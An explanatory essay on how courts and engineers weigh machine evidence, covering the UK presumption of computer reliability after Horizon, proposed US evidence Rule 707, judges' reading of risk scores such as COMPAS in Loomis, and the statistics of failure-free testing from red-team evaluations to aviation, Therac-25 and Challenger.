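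The presumption can also be hard to rebut. A subpostmaster could see that her cash did not match the figure on the screen, but Fujitsu held the records of known bugs. The judge found that Fujitsu would often blame user error unless somebody ruled it out. A right to rebut is of little use to a defendant who needs evidence of a fault before anyone will investigate the computer, and needs an investigation to find that evidence.

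Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on the presumption. Mayer Brown describes the consultation's proposals as "maintaining the existing presumption". Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, and cites a bug in the courts' own software that made evidence disappear or seem to. The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Lord Beamish complained in the House of Lords about the "absurdity" of keeping it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He also asked the government to deal with the issue in civil procedure as well as in criminal cases.

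AI makes the presumption harder to interpret. The research project Probable Futures told the ministry that the presumption is outdated now that the justice system uses systems whose outputs are uncertain. An accounting program that reports a false balance has malfunctioned, but a face-recognition program that names the wrong man may be working as intended, because its designers built it to return the most similar face. A court that presumes such a program was "operating correctly" still doesn't know how often it names the wrong person.

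### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have tried the opposite approach to AI evidence, making the party that offers it prove that it is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already does this for expert witnesses. An expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used AI, the court can examine the AI under the same rule. But the rule doesn't cover witnesses who are not experts. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it, which no rule squarely prevents.

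Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's tests to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main objections. The American Association for Justice feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Other commentators feared that only rich litigants could afford the experts.

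On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its chair, Furman, explains the decision in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require both notice to the other side and, except in exceptional circumstances, an expert. It then held the new draft for specialists in technology and law to examine at the autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

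The draft's explanatory note would let a party prove reliability, in those exceptional cases, with tests and studies "indicating a low rate of error". That rate can mislead a jury just as "2 in a million" might have misled the High Court. Suppose that a face-recognition program wrongly matches a photograph to only 1 in 100,000 strangers, and the police search a database of a million people. They should expect about 10 false matches. Even if the culprit is in the database and the program finds him, a man known only to have matched has just a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. The note partly addresses this problem by telling judges to ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand and suggesting that they warn juries that machine output can be wrong, but it does not tell judges to ask how many people the program searched.

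The autumn event took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the expert panels struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", so it remained unclear when the rule would apply. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin looks for a solution in hearsay law instead. However, Furman reports that the committee thought hearsay rules were unlikely to apply because nobody can cross-examine a program.

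Even the revised rule would probably not have helped the subpostmasters. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That covers a face-recognition program and perhaps the risk scores some judges see when setting bail or sentencing, but Horizon mostly recorded transactions and added them up.

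## How do judges read risk scores about people?

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and sometimes again when they sentence him. The score describes how likely he is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues argue that the meaning of these scores is unclear to the people who use them and even to those who design the systems. One reason is that many of the tools don't output a probability.

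COMPAS, a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe, prints three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Each bar shows a rank from 1 to 10. A 10 puts the defendant in the highest tenth of a comparison group, but it doesn't show what share of people with a 10 reoffend. That share might be 45 per cent if 20 per cent of the whole group reoffended, or 90 per cent if 60 per cent did, and the bar would look the same in both cases.

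The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use for bail decisions, rates a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime on separate six-point scales, and gives a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. It calculates all three from the defendant's age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula combines these results with other considerations to produce a recommendation, which the judge can ignore (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Other tools give only a category, such as "low", "moderate" or "high". According to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), most of these tools seem to use older statistical methods, though people often call them AI.

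### When most "high risk" people do not reoffend

Someone has to choose the threshold for "high risk", and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that no data can determine where to set it. If a designer labels people with a 35 per cent chance of reoffending "high risk", about two-thirds of them will not reoffend.

Violent crime is rarer, so a much larger share of the people flagged for it can be people who would not commit it. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released. A tool flags 30 of these 50, and also 120 of the other 950. Only 30 of the 150 flagged people, or 20 per cent, would commit a violent crime. The flag is still informative, because only about 2.4 per cent of the 850 unflagged people would do so. It gives a judge reason to worry more about a defendant, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the defendant will probably attack someone.

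The tool in this example classifies 86 per cent of defendants correctly, but a useless tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 95 per cent. Researchers therefore prefer to measure discrimination, which is how well a tool's scores separate people who go on to offend from those who don't. In a review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six pretrial tools scored between 64 and 73 per cent on this measure, where 50 is no better than chance. Very few studies report calibration, so a court may have no reliable way to turn a score into a rate. The studies mostly count new arrests or convictions, so they miss unreported crime.

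### What court staff think the categories mean

When a risk report doesn't print a rate, people supply their own. In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) studied 309 people who work in American juvenile courts. About 15 per cent were judges or magistrates, and most of the rest were probation officers, who write the reports that judges read. Each participant read about Michael, a 15-year-old whose first arrest was for simple assault and whose risk level was low, moderate, high or very high. They then estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year.

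The average estimate was 17 per cent for "low", 37 for "moderate", 51 for "high" and only a few points higher for "very high". Individual answers ranged from 0 to 50 per cent for "low" and from 0 to more than 80 for "high". No published rates existed for the categories, so nobody could say which answers were right, but such different answers could not all be right about the same boy. Thirty-three participants said that the reports in their area stated a percentage, although 18 of them worked in states whose tools had no such figures.

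The participants also estimated the risk for a typical youth in each category. This time the average was 61 per cent for "high" and 73 per cent for "very high". They may have thought that a boy with one minor arrest didn't fit the label, or they may have spread their answers out because they now saw all four categories together. The judges' averages were a little lower than the probation staff's, at 56 and 70 per cent.

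After learning that Michael had failed a drug test, participants said how likely they were to send him to an institution or recommend it. The category had no detectable direct effect on their answers, but their own percentage estimates of his risk did predict those answers. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher put their chance of sending him away about 2 points higher. This doesn't prove that the estimates drove the decisions, because harsher people may simply give higher estimates, but it suggests that two judges could see the same risk category and treat the same boy differently.

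Printing the rearrest rate beside the score helps less than one might expect. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (2016), Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues gave summaries of six real cases to 200 practitioners, including 24 judges, along with prosecutors, public defenders and probation officers. Participants estimated each offender's chance of a new arrest within three years. They then saw the offender's score, with a table or graph of the rearrest rate for every score, and estimated again.

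| Case | Rearrest rate for that score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72% | 74% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 64% | 61% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 35% | 31% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 48% | 45% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 64% | 50% |

Participants' first estimates averaged about 15 percentage points above the printed rates, and seeing those rates reduced the difference by less than a quarter. In the second drug case, people who had read "26 per cent" still put the risk at 50 per cent. They may have had good reasons, since the summaries covered matters that the scale ignored, such as drug use and employment. But if these offenders were typical of people with their scores, the average estimate was too high in all six cases. Ruback and colleagues suggest that practitioners saw the cases as exceptions, or thought that the score added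 nothing to a criminal record they had already read. Participants preferred a full breakdown of the score to the total alone, but the breakdown made no detectable difference to their estimates.

A report can also state the same risk as a chance of harm or a chance of no harm. Ruback and colleagues describe an experiment by Scurich and John in which people more often chose to commit a person to an institution if they read that he was 26 per cent likely to be violent than if they read that he was 74 per cent likely to be nonviolent. Jurors' ratings seem to depend on the format too. Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* concerns a tool for assessing sexual offenders. An expert can give the tool's result as a category, as a comparison with other offenders, or as a rate such as "30% reoffended in 5 years".

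### Loomis and the written warning

The leading American case on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS gave him a high score on all three risk measures. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

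The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. An expert for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that the judge had based his sentence on group data.

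The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the scores. They may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. A judge who considers them must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court also required a written warning with five points in any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores:

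- Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores as a trade secret.
- The scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
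- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These cautions are sensible, but they don't include how many people with a high score reoffend. The court was also poorly informed. In a separate opinion, included in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Other people can't easily check which a judge has done. For example, the trial judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the score, but nobody else could verify this.

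Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, a German research network, the warnings changed people's estimates of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. The warnings also did not help people identify the defendants who went on to reoffend. Simpler language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. Judges might respond differently, but a warning that casts doubt on a number without offering a better one gives anyone little help in making a decision.

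### Two true statements about COMPAS

The warning about minority offenders refers to a dispute that began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. According to the Wisconsin court's summary, the analysis found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, while white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe disputed this. Much of the argument was about which group of people a percentage should refer to. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how a tool's scores can have the same meaning for two groups while its errors fall much more heavily on one of them.

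| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked "high risk" | 500 | 250 |
| New arrests among them | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Marked "low risk" | 500 | 750 |
| New arrests among them | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| People with no new arrest | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, marked "high risk" | 200 (33%) | 100 (14%) |

The tool's maker can truthfully say that 60 per cent of the people labelled "high risk" in each group are rearrested. It can also be true, as a critic might say, that among people who were not rearrested, those in group A were more than twice as likely to have been given that label. The maker's figure is a share of the people with the label, while the critic compares shares of the people with no new arrest. Confusing these two kinds of share is called the error of the transposed conditional.

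The tool's designer can't fix this by working harder, because the base rates differ: 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B have a new arrest. Let p be a group's base rate, v the share of "high" labels that are followed by a new arrest, and s the share of people with a new arrest who had the "high" label. The share of people with no new arrest who nevertheless had the label is then

s × p × (1 − v) / (v × (1 − p)).

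If v and s are the same in both groups, this share must be larger in the group with the larger p, unless the tool makes no false accusations. The designer could require a higher score to label someone in group A "high risk", but the label would then mean different things in the two groups.

A judge deciding about one labelled defendant needs the first percentage. A legislature deciding whether to adopt the tool should also look at the second, which describes the burden on people who would have caused no trouble. Neither percentage shows whether the base rates are fair. McPhee and colleagues note that black youths face a greater risk of arrest partly because the police presence is heavier where they live. If police catch a larger share of the offenders in group A, labelled defendants who are rearrested at the same rate in both groups are not committing crimes at the same rate.

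### What changes when judges get the scores

The best evidence on how scores affect real decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County. Judges there choose between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, and a signature bond, which requires only a signature. In some cases, chosen essentially at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

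Judges who did not see the formula's recommendation made the same choice in about 70 per cent of cases, and those who saw it did so in about 75 per cent. In most disagreements, whether or not the judge had seen the recommendation, it was harsher than the judge's decision.

To test whether the scores improved decisions, the researchers considered two kinds of mistake: cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, but because the two sets of cases were alike on average, the researchers could still estimate the difference in their error rates. They found no significant improvement. For missed court dates and violent crime, following the formula in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judges made, largely because it would have imposed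 cash bail on more people who did not need it.

These are not the trial's final results, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that such a trial's design can affect how judges respond to the scores. Still, other field studies also found small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing. They cite Viljoen and colleagues, who reviewed 22 studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but considered the evidence weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time, which is evidence against the fear that judges will come to obey such tools automatically.

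A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, 340 judges sentenced an imaginary defendant. Risk information made them less likely to lock him up if he was relatively affluent and more likely if he was relatively poor. *Judging Risk* reports that judges vary widely in how they use scores at sentencing and are divided in their attitudes. According to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in pretrial hearings cited the scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. The judge who sentenced Loomis similarly described the score as support for a view he had reached from other facts.

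A judge can understand a risk score correctly and still depart from it. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making* describes a survey in which eight in ten judges thought a sentence should reflect both blame and the risk of reoffending. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but give him a short sentence because of his age.

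### The prediction a judge makes without a score

Defenders of risk scores reply that judges without them also have to predict. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes the decision to set money bail as "at its heart, a prediction". Judges seldom state this prediction as a number, so nobody can check whether it is calibrated or whether similar defendants get similar predictions.

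Researchers who reconstructed such predictions have found errors in them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in which the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They were too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people who faced a serious one. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could have reduced crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. That algorithm was more sophisticated than the tools most courts use, and the Dane County formula did worse than the judges. These results support testing a particular tool against the judges who would use it, rather than trusting scores in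 general.

The main objection is that judges treat a group's rate as a fact about one person. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, wrote in its guide that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". Yet the trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The Wisconsin Department of Corrections acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision could score medium or high for violence despite never having committed a violent offence.

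If this objection ruled out all group data, it would also rule out the judge's experience, because she relies on the defendants she remembers when she thinks that a man with this record will fail on probation. A better version of the objection is that he also belongs to groups other than the one the score puts him in. Suppose that half of the people with his score have a steady job, and that 30 per cent of those with a job are arrested again, compared with 64 per cent of those without one. The rate for everyone with his score is then 47 per cent. If the tool ignores employment, a judge who knows that he has a job should put his risk nearer 30 per cent than 47.

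Extra facts help judges only if they predict misbehaviour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. Those who did better than the algorithm were less likely than others to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misbehaviour.

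## How much does an engineer's very small failure rate establish?

Researchers can check a risk score against rearrests because there are plenty to count. Engineers often have to vouch for systems that should almost never fail, such as an airliner's flight controls, and their tests may produce no failures at all. Tests without failures support a claim about the failure rate, but usually a much weaker one than people expect.

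Suppose that an AI agent completes 300 test tasks without a failure, and that the tasks are independent and typical of its real work. If the agent fails on a share p of all tasks, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails on 2 per cent of tasks would pass all 300 only about once in 430 attempts. With a failure rate of 1 per cent it would pass 4.9 per cent of the time, and with a rate of 0.1 per cent, 74 per cent of the time. The clean run is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 2 per cent and almost no evidence against 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a 5 per cent chance:

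(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean tests it gives a bound of 1 per cent. A claim of "below 0.1 per cent" needs about 3,000 clean tests. If one test fails, a tester needs about 470 tests, instead of 300, to support "below 1 per cent", and if two fail, about 630.

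Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were reporting that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 50 such operations and no deaths can claim only that the death rate is below about 6 per cent.

AI testers can easily overcount their independent tests, because many test sets contain families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, so the bound rises from 1 per cent to roughly 3.4 per cent. Kaur counts a hundred attacks by an expert who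 adapts each one to the result of the last as only one independent test.

Published results often leave out what a reader needs for such corrections. Anthropic tested its early model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported that 4 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. From these figures, Kaur could calculate a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 3.1 per cent for the share of prompts affected. No reader could calculate the share of responses affected, which matters more to users.

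How much a test run with no harmful answers should change a tester's mind depends on which failure rates she is comparing. Suppose she wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests or to 0.5 per cent. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean answers multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. Even one harmful answer among the 520 would favour the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate should give about five. But if the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, 520 clean answers multiply the odds by only 1.3, because a model with either rate would probably answer all 520 requests safely.

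### What the 95 per cent refers to

The 95 per cent describes the method of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not follow that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. Drawing that conclusion repeats the error of transposing the conditional, and how misleading it is depends on the base rate.

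Suppose a laboratory gives 300 tests to each of 1,000 systems, of which 900 are bad and fail on 1 per cent of tasks, and 100 are good and never fail. About 44 of the bad systems pass all 300 tests by luck, along with all 100 good ones. The laboratory can truthfully report a failure rate "below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence" for each of these 144 systems, yet 31 per cent of them are bad. If 900 of the systems had been good and 100 bad, only about 5 of the 905 that passed would be bad, but the laboratory would have issued the same report for each.

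The wrong reading sometimes gives the right number. If someone starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible, then after 300 tests without a failure she should be about 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. But starting there means expecting the system to fail half the time, which would be odd for a product that a competent company is about to sell. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that analysts should openly include what they already know in the calculation, because "it is better to be candid than conservative".

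*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule's caution accumulates when analysts combine several risks. Suppose a machine fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed 300 tests. An analyst who adds the ten bounds of 1 per cent gets a failure rate of up to 10 per cent for the machine. But if the parts' failure rates added up to 1 per cent, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of all ten passing every test. The same tests therefore support a bound of 1 per cent for the whole machine.

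Researchers misread these figures too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, scientists, doctors and statisticians interpret statistical results. In one of these studies, Hoekstra and colleagues told 562 Dutch students and researchers that a professor had found a 95 per cent confidence interval for an average, with a lower limit of 0.1 as well as an upper limit of 0.4, and asked them to judge six statements about it. All six were false, but only about 2 per cent of participants rejected them all, and experience made no meaningful difference.

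Other studies in the review found that many researchers expect about 95 per cent of repeat experiments to give an average inside the first experiment's interval. The true figure is about 83 per cent, because chance affects the first experiment as well as the repeat.

The 2 per cent figure may exaggerate the confusion. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, object that the survey's design may have produced the result, and that agreeing with some of its statements isn't necessarily a mistake. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, had already told other critics that nothing in the data suggested participants had a correct alternative reading. Lytsy and colleagues also found studies whose answer keys were wrong, including one that gave "a 95% likelihood" that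 the true value lies in the interval as the best answer. A reader therefore can't assume that an expert who quotes a confidence bound is using it correctly.

### A billion hours without a failure

Aviation requirements commonly limit catastrophic failures of a system to fewer than 1 in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to support the claim that a system meets the limit, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system.

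In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, considered a stricter target of a 1 in a billion chance of failure over a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours, on average, before it first failed. A tester with one copy could expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies could expect to wait 114 years. The systems are so expensive that tests rarely include more than ten copies.

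Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. Over six versions, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the failure rate kept falling at the same pace, the program would meet the target once 23 faults were gone. But the 23rd would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

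Littlewood and Strigini explain that the early progress doesn't last because the faults that cause frequent failures come to light first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures to be confident that it hasn't.

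A system that acts rarely is easier to test, at least in theory. If it receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. At one input a month, it takes 16 days. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so a tester can't simulate years of flying in a few weeks this way.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for predicting a system's future reliability from a record without failures. If an observer knows only that the system has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). It therefore has an even chance of running for another T hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million.

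A company's good reputation helps less than one might hope. If its last ten systems all met their safety target, an assessor with no other evidence should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss it. The same chance applies to a tax tool getting its next answer wrong after ten right ones. It is far larger than a claimed failure rate of 1 in a billion.

The same problem arises with driverless cars. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so a company's cars would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse. Zhao and colleagues think the eventual target may be nearer 1 fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and showing that would take 30 billion miles without one. When they wrote in 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in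 simulation, but simulated miles are only as good as the simulator is accurate. The cars' software also changes during testing, so miles driven by an earlier version are weaker evidence about the current one.

Matching human drivers may not satisfy the public. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and in his view 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a company can establish their rate much sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes doesn't prove a low rate of fatal ones.

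### Doubt about the argument itself

Airliners nevertheless have an excellent safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, besides testing a system, engineers study how it works, look for everything that could go wrong, and check that the design deals with it. This gives them some confidence that the system has few faults or none, so a clean test supports a stronger prediction. If they are 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, n clean hours make another 10n clean hours likely. Without that knowledge, there is only an even chance of another n. The prediction then depends on whether the 95 per cent is justified.

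Carefully argued safety claims do sometimes turn out to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, and propose a formula that takes this possibility into account. Let L be the failure rate that the engineers claim, c their confidence in the claim, and H the worst failure rate they consider possible if the claim is false. The chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most

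c × L + (1 − c) × H.

Suppose engineers claim a rate of 10^−9, or 1 in a billion flights, with 99 per cent confidence, and are sure that the rate is no worse than 10^−3, or 1 in 1,000. The result is

0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5,

or 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent chance that the claim is false. If the engineers strengthened their claim to 1 in a trillion, the result would hardly change. Raising their confidence to 99.9 per cent would cut it to a tenth. So would a backup system that kept the worst case down to 1 in 10,000.

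The true rate may still be 1 in a billion or better. The 1 in 100,000 is the most pessimistic average that fits the engineers' beliefs, and a cautious passenger should use it for an early flight.

Flights without an accident improve the figure because they make the bad case less believable. A system that fails once in 1,000 flights would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 5,000 safely, so an assessor who sees that record can almost rule out that failure rate. But she can't rule out a rate of 1 in 5,000, which would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same record. A cautious assessor therefore has to revise the assumed bad rate as the evidence grows, each time choosing the one that makes the next flight most dangerous given the record so far. For the example above, this gives approximately these figures.

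| Flights without an accident | Highest average risk on the next flight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 26 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 210 million |

After a million flights without a failure, the failure rate that engineers can justify is still almost five times the claimed rate. In Bishop and colleagues' example, engineers who start with 80 per cent confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 need 1,000 failure-free missions before they can justify a rate of even 1 in 10,000.

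This is an argument for introducing a new system slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method called bootstrapping, in which a few copies operate first and their record helps justify a larger fleet. In the first year the engineers might need confidence in only 100,000 hours of use, which 10,000 hours of testing could provide if there is good prior evidence about the design. The safety researcher Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests on tests and accumulated experience alone. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users run a greater risk, but think this is ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage.

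The formula's main weakness is that somebody has to supply c and H. An assessor who can't rule out that the system would fail every time must set H to 1, and the result becomes 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. In a 2011 article looking back on their earlier work, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complained that engineers were not collecting such evidence, for example on how often a property that someone had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

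They also reported that some practitioners they respected opposed putting probabilities on design faults at all, because the numbers tempt engineers to deceive themselves. Ladkin (2005) thought it best to give up claims of extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence benefits engineers and the public. Their reply is convincing as long as the doubt stays in the calculation, but in two well-known cases the official figure left it out.

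### The Therac-25 and the Space Shuttle

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. In 1983 the company drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. The company put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10^−11, or 1 in 100 billion. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the machine's history, reported in 1993 that the company gave no justification for this number. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the machine, and some of them died.

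The company's analysis covered failing hardware and random electronic disturbances. The company assumed testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. One such error could cause an overdose if the operator corrected the treatment settings quickly. Another made the software skip a check of the machine's position on every 256th pass through a routine. The estimate of 1 in 100 billion might have been reasonable for the failures the analysis covered, but it could not be the chance of an overdose.

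After the second accident, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the problem. It modified the machine and announced that safety had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but four more overdoses followed. An engineer using Bishop and colleagues' formula would have had to ask how sure the company was that it had found the cause.

Experts disagreed openly about the risk of flying the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose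 only one.

Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it could not show which estimate was right, because they support only an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the risk per flight, which is compatible with both. The accident was much stronger evidence. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 per cent under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, but 1 in 4,000 under the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who had given the managers' figure a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the engineers' figure 1 per cent, should have been about 90 per cent sure of the engineers' figure after the accident. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights.

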